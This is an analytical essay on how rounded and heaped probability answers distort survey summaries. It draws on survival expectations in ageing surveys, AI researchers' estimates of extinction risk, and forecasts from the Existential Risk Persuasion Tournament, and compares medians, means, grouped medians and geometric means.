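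Older people's apparent optimism has a similar explanation. The English survey asks people aged 66 to 69 how likely they are to live to 80, and people aged 70 to 74 how likely they are to live to 85. Someone who answers 50 at both 69 and 71 seems to have become more hopeful, but may only have repeated a stock answer. Among 4,795 people who had moved up to a later target age, Comerford found 185 who gave the same answer, other than 0 or 100, in three consecutive interviews without reporting better health. For 102 of them, that answer was 50.

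Comerford concludes that the distortion lies in how people report their beliefs, and that one group's beliefs are no more optimistic than another's. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain, because the differences between groups would also disappear if people really believed that unlikely events were likelier than they are and that likely events were less likely.

How often people answer 0 or 100 also varies between countries in ways that health can't explain. In a 2006 survey of people over 50 in 14 European countries and Israel, which Comerford also analysed, 24.8 percent of Irish respondents said they were 100 percent sure of living another 11 to 15 years, the highest share of any country. The lowest was 4.8 percent, among Czechs. Danes gave this answer about three times as often as Belgians, though life expectancy was a year lower in Denmark. A difference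 between two countries' means therefore partly reflects how willing people are to use the ends of the scale.

Some researchers now use language models to simulate survey respondents, but the models have trouble with the ends of the scale. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents based only on demographic details overestimated their chances of living to a given age, and their answers heaped at a few numbers. When asked about working full-time after 63, real respondents split into a group with low expectations and a group with high ones, while the simulated respondents clustered in the middle. Basing the simulations on survey answers restored the two groups, but the models still had difficulty with extreme responses.

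### What rounding costs in accuracy

One way to measure the cost of rounding is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event has a probability p and someone reports r, the expected score is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (p − r)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, even for a perfect forecaster. The second is the penalty for reporting r instead of p. If a person rounds to the nearest 10 percent, r is within 0.05 of p, so the penalty is at most 0.0025. If the probabilities are spread evenly over the scale, the average penalty for rounding to the nearest w is w²/12, and the average of the first term is one sixth.

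| Rounding to the nearest | Largest cost | Average cost | Increase in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 10 percent | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| 25 percent | 0.0156 | 0.0052 | 3% |
| 50 percent | 0.0625 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 100 percent (only 0 or 100) | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 50% |

By this measure, the most common habits, rounding to the nearest 5 or 10, add very little error. The table is calculated for a forecaster who knew the exact probability, and for someone whose beliefs are already 15 points out, rounding is an even smaller part of the error. But the measure gives little weight to mistakes about rare events. Rounding 4 percent to 0 adds only 0.0016 to the expected score, but it would lead someone deciding whether to insure a $500,000 house to calculate an expected loss of zero instead of $20,000. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters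 by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the penalty is infinite if the event occurs after a forecast of 0.

The HRS answers about survival have much bigger errors than ordinary rounding could produce. *Who can predict their own demise?* compares people's stated chances of living to 75 with whether they did. People who gave higher chances tended to survive more often. But the errors were larger than if everybody had answered 50, and the answers were less accurate than life tables that used only age and sex. On average, people put their chances almost 9 points too low. Confident mistakes probably explain part of the large errors, since someone who says 100 and dies before 75 has four times the squared error of someone who says 50.

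Analysts may be able to recover some of the information in the answers by not taking them at face value. Comerford used answers given in England in 2010 and 2011 to predict who would be dead five to seven years later. One correction added a term for how far the answer was from 50, and the other used a person's rank among everyone asked about the same target age. Either correction raised the pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of how well a model fits, from under 3 percent to over 6 percent. Part of the improvement may come from predicting who stopped taking part rather than who died, because Comerford counted everyone missing from the later survey as dead.

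If one person answers 50 because they are sure the chance is even, and another because they have no idea, no later correction can separate them. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people answer with either a single number or a range, as a few exploratory surveys have done. The first person could then write 50, and the second 20 to 80.

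## AI researchers' probabilities of human extinction

When AI researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, the hardest answer to interpret is 5 percent, as 50 percent was in the Health and Retirement Study. The median has been 5 percent in most versions of the question since 2016, and news reports usually repeat that figure. The median can stay the same even when opinion changes a great deal.

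### The questions and the results

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the source of the forecasts about automating all human work, has asked about catastrophe in two ways.

One survey question asks respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

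It was unclear what respondents counted as "extremely bad", so the 2022 survey added more direct questions. The general question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same result. The 2023 survey added a 100-year question, which was the general question with a time limit. Each respondent saw at most one of the three.

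| Question | Year | People answering | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2016 | not given | 5% | not given | not given |
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not given |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
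| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | not given |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2022 share comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Grace and colleagues give the other figures in their tables and text. The latest answers are from October 2023, so all the figures are now dated.

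The mean answer to the outcomes question fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while the median stayed at 5 percent. Chance differences between the two samples are very unlikely to explain a fall that large. Most of it seems to come from a drop in very high answers. In 2022, 9 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50 percent chance, whereas in 2023 only about 10 percent gave them at least a 25 percent chance.

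The direct questions do not show the same fall. The mean for the general question rose by half a point (95 percent confidence interval for the change roughly −3.3 to +4.3 points). A drop of five points on that question is therefore implausible. I would not conclude from the outcomes question alone that researchers became less worried. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, which may have affected the answers.

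The 2023 means are also hard to reconcile. Extinction is only one kind of extremely bad outcome, yet the mean was 16.2 percent for the general question and 9 percent for the outcomes question. The format may explain part of the difference. Someone who has no idea might write 50 in a single box, but would put about 20 in each of five. Both medians were 5 percent, so a reader who saw only the medians would miss the discrepancy.

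The control question has a similar problem. It describes one way the catastrophe in the general question could happen, so its probability can't be higher, but its median and mean answers were higher in both years. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the cause could be noise, or the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. Noise is a weaker explanation for 2023, when chance alone would produce a gap that large between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

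### Why the median stayed at 5 percent

In the 2023 outcomes question, 42 percent of the 2,704 respondents answered less than 5 percent, about 20 percent answered from 5 to just under 10, and 38 percent answered 10 or more. Most of the middle group presumably wrote exactly 5. The median was 5, and it would still have been 5 if about 200 people had lowered their answer from 5 to 1, or if more than 300 had raised theirs from 5 to 10.

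In 2022 the median answer was 5 percent, but 48 percent of the 559 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If about a dozen respondents had written 10 instead of 5, the median would have been 10 percent, and it would then have halved to 5 percent in 2023.

An invented survey of eleven people shows both effects. The column for the grouped median is explained below.

| Change from the first survey | Answers (percent) | Median | Grouped median | Mean | Share at 10 or more |
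|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 5 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 36% |
| All answers except the 5s rise | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 30, 40, 70, 95 | 5 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 36% |
| All answers except the 5s fall | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 10, 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 18% |
| One 5 becomes 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 45% |
| Two 5s become 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 55% |

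The median stays the same in the second row, even though eight of the eleven people have become more worried, some of them drastically. It doubles in the last row, where two people have changed their answers by five points each.

This also best explains why the control question's median in 2023 was twice the general question's. The share of people answering 10 percent or more was 47 percent for the general question and 51 percent for the control question. This four-point difference was enough to double the median because the two shares fall on either side of 50 percent.

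### Confidence intervals with no width

Analysts often measure the uncertainty of a median by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the survey answers, allowing each answer to appear more than once, and records the median. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95 percent of those medians is the 95 percent confidence interval.

For the 2023 outcomes question, 42 percent of answers were under 5. The median of a resample would fall below 5 only if that share rose to at least half. With 2,704 people, the share typically varies by about one percentage point between resamples, so nearly every resample has a median of exactly 5, and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 5.

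The calculation is correct, and it shows that another sample of similar researchers would probably also have a median answer of 5. It doesn't measure how precisely the researchers know their own opinions, or whether somebody who wrote 5 would have accepted 3 or 7. It also doesn't account for the effects of how the question was worded or who chose to reply.

The same method gives a very wide interval when the median respondent is near the edge of a heap. For the 2022 outcomes question, roughly one resample in six would have a median of 10, so the interval would run from 5 to 10. The interval would be the same for the 2023 control question, where about a quarter of resamples would have a median below 10. An analyst could therefore report perfect precision for one question and a twofold range for another, even though opinions on the two are similar.

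A grouped median, which works much like the New York Fed's interpolated median for inflation forecasts, avoids most of this by treating each rounded answer as an interval. If 5 stands for anything from 2.5 to 7.5, the analyst spreads the people who answered 5 evenly over that interval and finds the point with half of all respondents below it:

grouped median = L + w × (n/2 − F)/f

Here L is the lower end of the interval containing the middle respondent, w is its width, n is the number of respondents, F is the number below the interval and f is the number inside it. In the first invented survey, this gives 2.5 + 5 × (5.5 − 4)/3 = 5.0. The result rises to 6.3 when one respondent moves from 5 to 10 and to 8.1 when a second does so, so it does not suddenly double.

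For the 2023 outcomes question, the grouped median is about 4.5 percent. The published figures for 2022 do not include the share of respondents who answered exactly 5 percent, but if it was as large as in 2023, the grouped median that year was about 7 percent. On that assumption, the grouped median fell between the two surveys, a decline that the ordinary median does not show. The exact values depend on the range of beliefs that an answer of 5 percent is taken to represent. People who believe 3 percent might well have written 1 or 2, and if the range is therefore set at 3.5 to 7.5 percent, the grouped medians become 7.1 percent for 2022 and 5.1 percent for 2023.

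The grouped median still ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, so it is 5.0 in each of the first three rows of the invented survey.

### Common misreadings

The 5 percent median means that the researcher in the middle gives extremely bad outcomes a 5 percent chance, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains. It does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The share who gave them at least a 50 percent chance, which comes closest to a count of those who "expect" them, was 3 percent in 2016 and 9 percent in 2022.

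*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, makes the same kind of mistake when it summarises an earlier survey's date forecasts as "10% answered 2026". The 10 percent was the average probability respondents gave that machines could do every task by a given year, not the share of respondents who named that year.

Journalists have also confused the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports a "mean prediction" of 5 percent for both the general question and the 100-year question. That figure was the median, and the means were about three times as high, at 16.2 and 14.4 percent.

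The 2022 survey showed the general question to only a random subset of its 738 respondents, and 149 answered it. Another complaint, based on that number, is that hardly anyone answered these questions. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 95 percent of all respondents answered one of the three direct questions.

"Extinction" only loosely describes what respondents were asked about, because the direct questions also include permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

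The survey paper itself contains some errors that a reader can catch by comparing the median with the reported shares of respondents. Grace and colleagues write that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, while a chart in the preprint labels the same figures "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51 percent had answered the control question with more than 10 percent, its median would have been above 10 percent, which it was not.

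The preprint has a more serious error in its figures for people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines. In one table, 71 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, but in the next table their median is 5 percent, and these can't both be true. The 71 percent is probably the mistake, because if it were right, almost nobody who had thought about the subject a moderate amount would have answered 10 percent or more.

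### The answers that make up the mean

The general question had an interquartile range of 19 points in 2023, which is consistent with quartiles of 1 and 20 percent. If those were the quartiles, the lowest quarter of respondents answered at most 1 percent, the next at most 5 and the third at most 20, so together they contributed no more than 6.5 points to the mean of 16.2. The most worried quarter contributed at least 9.7 points, or 60 percent of the mean.

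Answers near 100 contribute the most per person to the mean. If the highest answer in the first invented survey were 100 instead of 30, the mean would rise from 8.1 to 14.5, and that one answer would make up 63 percent of the total. In a large survey, each 1 percent of respondents who answer 100 adds one point to the mean. AI Impacts notes that many answers of 0 and 1 percent may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this hardly affects the mean. Even if everyone who answered less than 5 on the 2023 outcomes question had written 1 and meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by less than half a point.

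The mean's usefulness depends heavily on whether the high answers are sincere and well founded. Some could be jokes or misreadings, and there is no direct way to tell from the survey. But if a tenth of the people in a field think their work is more likely than not to end in catastrophe, that is important, and the median doesn't reflect it, since it would be the same if they had all answered 6 percent.

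### Surveys of other groups in 2026

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the lowest was the same as the median answer among AI researchers in 2023.

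A month later, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The talk summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Audience members chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number, and 89 people answered both before and after the talk.

| Survey | People answering | Question | Median | Mean |
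|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | Caused by AI, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 89 | Caused by AI, companies largely unimpeded | 40 to 60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience after the talk, March 2026 | 89 | Caused by AI, companies largely unimpeded | 60 to 80% | 56.9% |

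These groups differ too much for the table to show a trend from 2023 to 2026. The summit question covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and pandemics, and most of the people invited had chosen careers in reducing such risks. They also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment much more likely. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction, and the instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded probably raised their answers further.

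Safety specialists might give higher answers because they know more, or they might have become specialists because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety ideas, which fits the first explanation. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines gave a median of 9 percent on the direct questions, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. But in the Harvard audience, where everyone was interested enough to attend, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to answers given before the talk. That fits the second explanation a little better, though 89 people at one event are too few to settle the question.

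The mean is about three times the median for the AI researchers, 1.4 times for the summit attendees and about equal to it for the Harvard audience. Answers cannot exceed 100 percent, so a group whose typical answer is high has less room for a long upper tail. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most for the least worried group. Even at the summit, the nine people who answered 70 percent or more accounted for at least 31 percent of the mean.

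The Harvard results also show how collecting answers in ranges can exaggerate a change in the median. Kestin and Soares report that the median, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose by 20 points because the middle answer moved into the next range, and no smaller change was possible.

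### Which figures to publish

The median is the hardest of these figures to dismiss as the work of a few alarmists. AI Impacts calculates that if the least worried 5 percent of respondents had dropped out early and another 5 percent had skipped the direct questions, the true median would still be 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent among people who had hardly thought about the subject, who were therefore unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern. It is stable partly because many respondents answered exactly 5 percent, but it still supports the claim that a typical researcher does not consider the risk negligible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) called such a guess by scientists about their own field "worthy of special note", but said it might reflect a misuse of small probabilities.

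The mean is better for anyone who wants a single forecast that takes account of every respondent. Means can also be added together. In the 2022 outcomes question, the mean probabilities were 17 percent for "on balance bad" and 14 percent for "extremely bad", so AI Impacts could say that researchers put 31 percent on AI making the world markedly worse. Medians can't be added like this. The five medians sum to only 60 percent in 2022 and 75 percent in 2023, although each respondent's answers had to sum to 100 percent.

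The share of respondents above a threshold shows how many researchers take the risk seriously, which is what many readers want to know, and a handful of answers near 100 percent can't distort it. But the threshold has to be stated exactly, because it is usually a round number that many respondents choose. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent, but the share who gave more than 5 percent may have been as low as 38 percent. Shares can also reveal differences that a verbal summary misses. AI Impacts says that seniority had little effect on the answers, but only 48 percent of people with at least 20 years in their field answered 5 percent or more, so their median must have been below 5 percent.

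A full histogram shows readers the heaps and the tail and lets them calculate whichever summary they prefer. But the choice of bars can hide or split a heap. Bars for "0 to 5" and "5 to 10", for example, look very different depending on which one includes the 5s. AI Impacts avoided this by drawing one column for each person, sorted by the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes. The charts clearly showed that answers of 50 percent or more became more common between 2016 and 2022, though the median was 5 percent both times.

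A chart of every answer is best where there is room for it. Where there is room for only a sentence, the median, the mean and the share of answers at or above some threshold are much more informative together than any of them alone. For the general question in 2023, the median was 5 percent, the mean was 16 percent, and 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. The ordinary median is the worst of the four for tracking opinion from one survey to the next, because whether it moves depends mostly on how close the middle respondent is to the edge of a cluster of identical answers.

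## Very small probabilities and zeros in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers who wrote 0 or 1 percent may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. This difference barely affects the mean but greatly affects the geometric mean of odds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, shows how much, because its participants could write probabilities as small as they liked. The smallest nonzero chance anyone gave of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 1 in 100 billion, and seven people wrote exactly 0.

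### The tournament and its medians

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. The institute's account of the AI forecasts, by Hadshar, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables list 88 superforecasters, so 80 must be too low.

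Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and explained their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year. So for questions about years after 2030, they also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored those predictions, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

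The institute's headline figures are medians. These are the ones for extinction caused by AI, where extinction means a world population below 5,000:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

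Participants made their last updates in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are dated.

The last two rows show that the groups disagree most about 2030 when the gap is measured as a ratio, but most about 2100 when it is measured in percentage points. The choice of measure also affects claims about whether people changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the gap on one question had shrunk from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, although one side's figure was still about ten times the other's.

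Answers varied much more within each group than between the groups' medians. Excluding zeros, the highest superforecaster answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. On a linear scale, about half of the superforecasters' answers appear as one clump near 0, and only a logarithmic scale shows that they differ by factors of thousands or millions. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two were far lower. For 2030, the experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

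A median works well with such data because answers of 0 and 1 in 100 billion both count as below the middle, so the analyst doesn't have to decide what the zero meant. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris, thinks people are much more likely to write 0.001 percent when they believe 0.000001 percent than the other way round. A few people might still understate a serious risk, but they could have little effect on a median.

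The median was still somewhat sensitive to which forecasters were included. Of the 88 superforecasters, 78 also answered a survey after the tournament. The median of their tournament forecasts was 0.225 percent, two-fifths lower than the median for all 88. Among the AI experts, leaving out eight of the 29 lowered the median from 3 to 2 percent.

Choosing respondents by their scores changes the result even more. Among the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, the medians were 0.088 percent for 16 superforecasters and 0.24 percent for five AI experts. High reciprocal scores may not identify the best forecasters, however. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, which may only show that they know one another well.

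### One set of answers, four summaries

Pooling all respondents gives 163 answers to the question about extinction from AI by 2100, 156 of them above zero. For the figures below, we first convert each person's answer P into a constant yearly risk, 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78), because there are 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. A yearly risk of a converts back into a total risk of 1 − (1 − a)^78.

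| Summary of the 156 answers above zero | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.00548% | 0.43% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The highest yearly figure is 22 times the lowest. A newspaper could report the tournament's estimate of the risk as 9 percent, 1 percent or less than half a percent, and each would be correctly calculated from the same answers.

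The two geometric means agree because a small probability and its odds are nearly the same number. They would have differed if the analyst had used the answers for 2100 directly, because the highest of these was about 92 percent, or odds of more than 11 to 1.

The 8.9 percent is also higher than the mean of the answers people gave. Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 92 percent. The mean is 46.5 percent. If we convert the answers to yearly risks, average those and convert back, we get 72 percent, because the second person's yearly risk is about 250 times the first person's. As with discount rates, the analyst should average the quantity that matters for the decision, here probably the risk by 2100. The median avoids the problem, since the same person is in the middle whether we rank yearly risks or risks by 2100.

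The gap between the summaries is widest for the rarest kind of event:

| Extinction by 2100 from | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean divided by geometric mean | Answers of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 12% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 11 | 5 of 157 |
| AI | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.43% | 21 | 7 of 163 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.6% | 0.10% | 0.073% | 22 | 10 of 161 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.65% | 0.0050% | 0.0037% | 178 | 9 of 159 |

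(These figures also leave out the zeros and go through yearly risks.)

In the last row, a single answer makes up 70 percent of the mean yearly risk. It was the highest anyone gave for natural causes, which include asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.885 percent a year, or a 50 percent chance of extinction by 2100. That answer is almost impossible to defend, because if the yearly risk had been that high for the last 2,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving them would have been about 1 in 50 million. The person may have said fifty-fifty because they had no idea, as many people do.

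The median is well below the mean in every row and closer to the geometric mean, though for AI the median is still more than twice the geometric mean.

### Dropping, replacing or keeping the zeros

Six of the seven people who gave extinction from AI a probability of 0 were superforecasters, as were all five who gave 0 for extinction from any cause. They probably rounded down a number that seemed too small to be worth entering. Some may have thought extinction impossible, but that seems an odd belief for people who had spent months on the arguments.

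An analyst can drop the zeros, replace them with a small number called a floor, or keep them.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.43% |
| Replaced with 1 in 10,000 | 8.6% | about 1% | 0.36% |
| Replaced with 1 in a million | 8.6% | about 1% | 0.30% |
| Replaced with 1 in a billion | 8.6% | about 1% | 0.22% |
| Replaced with 1 in a quadrillion | 8.6% | about 1% | 0.12% |
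| Kept as 0 | 8.6% | about 1% | 0 |

Restoring the zeros moves the middle of the list down by only three and a half places. The middle answer was 1 percent, a round number that several people probably gave, so the median may not change.

Dropping the zeros is the simplest treatment but the hardest to justify, because it treats the most sceptical participants as if they had no opinion. It also removes 6 of the 88 superforecasters but only 1 of the 75 other participants, which makes the two groups' forecasts look closer than they were.

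How much the floor matters depends on how many zeros there are. If a share z of the answers are 0, the floor is f and the other answers have a geometric mean of G, then for small probabilities the new geometric mean is approximately

G^(1−z) × f^z

Here z is about 4 percent, so making the floor a thousand times smaller lowers the result by only a quarter. With more zeros, the floor takes over. Suppose that six of ten forecasters give an event a 2 percent chance and the other four say 0:

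| Treatment of the four zeros | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Replaced with 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Replaced with 1 in a million | 1.2% | 2% | 0.039% |
| Replaced with 1 in a billion | 1.2% | 2% | 0.0024% |
| Kept as 0 | 1.2% | 2% | 0 |

Changing only a number the analyst made up lowers the geometric mean of odds by a factor of more than 800, from 2 percent to 0.0024 percent.

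The analyst could choose a floor less arbitrarily by using the smallest nonzero answer in the data, but in the tournament this would replace seven people's zeros with one other person's answer of 1 in 100 billion. A more principled method is to treat each 0 as an interval, as researchers have done with rounded answers in the Health and Retirement Study. This works for the mean and the median, but it gives no useful lower bound for the geometric mean, because the interval includes 0.

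An analyst who applies a floor has to apply it to tiny answers as well as zeros. If the analyst raises a 0 to 1 in a million but leaves another person's 1 in 100 billion unchanged, the person who answered 0 counts as the more worried of the two. About eight of the tournament's nonzero answers for AI were below 1 in a million. Raising those to 1 in a million as well would put the geometric mean above the 0.30 percent in the table.

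### When a tiny answer deserves its influence

A tiny nonzero answer raises the same problem. Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance, and consider what happens as a second forecaster's answer shrinks. (With two answers the median equals the mean.)

| Second forecaster's answer | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 5.00% | 0.033% |
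| 1 in 100 billion | 5.00% | 0.0001% |

When the second answer falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. By the last row, the second forecaster's answer almost completely outweighs the first's in the geometric mean.

Whether this is right depends on what the second forecaster knows. Going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the odds about tenfold, which takes as much evidence as going from 50 percent to 9 percent. Reaching 1 in 100 billion takes eight more steps of the same size. Someone with good records of past events can sometimes justify a probability that low, as might an astronomer who has tracked every large asteroid near the Earth's orbit. It is hard to think of evidence about AI in 2100 that could justify such a low number, and the first forecaster's 10 percent is some evidence against it.

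A forecaster's own doubts also limit how low the answer can sensibly go. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning gives a risk of 1 in a million, but they see a 1 percent chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 percent. Their overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. To honestly report a figure close to 1 in a million, they would have to put the chance of a mistake well below 1 in 10,000.

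We can't easily check whether anyone is that good. If a forecaster gives many independent events a chance of 1 in a million, an observer must see about 3,000 of them fail to happen to be 95 percent sure that the true rate is even below 1 in 1,000. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), an exchange about forecasting and extreme risks, accepts that it is unclear how much superforecasting training methods can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events, though it also notes that critics of such forecasts rely on tacit probabilities of their own. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events.

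However, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that rounding geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. This is a good reason to take the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, which no record of geopolitical events is long enough to test.

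Experienced forecasters may also have become careless near 0 because the Brier score gives little weight to mistakes about rare events. If an event has a 1 percent chance, a forecast of 0 even gets a better expected score than a forecast of 3 percent. *The problem with the Brier score* uses a similar example to argue that the score encourages very small or zero forecasts. Someone who has won tournaments scored this way has had little practice at distinguishing 0.1 percent from 0.001 percent.

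The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored answers to the tournament's short-term questions and found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about existential risk. Participants' track records so far therefore don't justify giving the lowest answers extra weight.

A later project shows that a tiny answer can also be mostly about timing. The institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Weighting the two groups equally, the mean is 12.6 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8 percent. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group answered 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent, so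 both summaries are 35 percent. The sceptics evidently thought AI could do harm but were confident that any disaster would come late, and an analyst who lets their 0.1 percent dominate the forecast for 2100 is relying heavily on that confidence.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Very small answers may also depend on how the researcher asks the question. The institute put the tournament's extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median answers were 5 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

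The researchers then gave the same people a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median answer for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Reduction |
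|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. Choosing between the mean and the median does not change any result in the tournament by nearly as much. Both probabilities are medians, so switching to the median would not have revealed the problem.

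The researchers changed at least two things at once. They replaced percentages with "1 in X" and showed people examples of rare events, and either change could have lowered the answers. People filling in a percentage box may think only of numbers between 1 and 99, so that someone who means "extremely unlikely" writes 1 or 2. People shown a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may assume that their answer should be of that order. They were also answering for the second time, and could have taken the new wording as a hint that their first answer was too high.

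Separating the effect of the "1 in X" format from that of the examples would take four groups of new respondents. Two groups would see percentages and two would see "1 in X", with examples shown to one group in each pair. A further variation would replace the rare examples with common ones, such as a die landing on five. If people then gave much higher answers, the examples would account for most of the difference.

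Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute's researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. For these people, the answer means "as unlikely as anything you can offer me", so the figure depends on which events the researchers list. An analyst who replaces "never" with 100 million years, or 0 with 1 in a million, determines the figure in much the same way.

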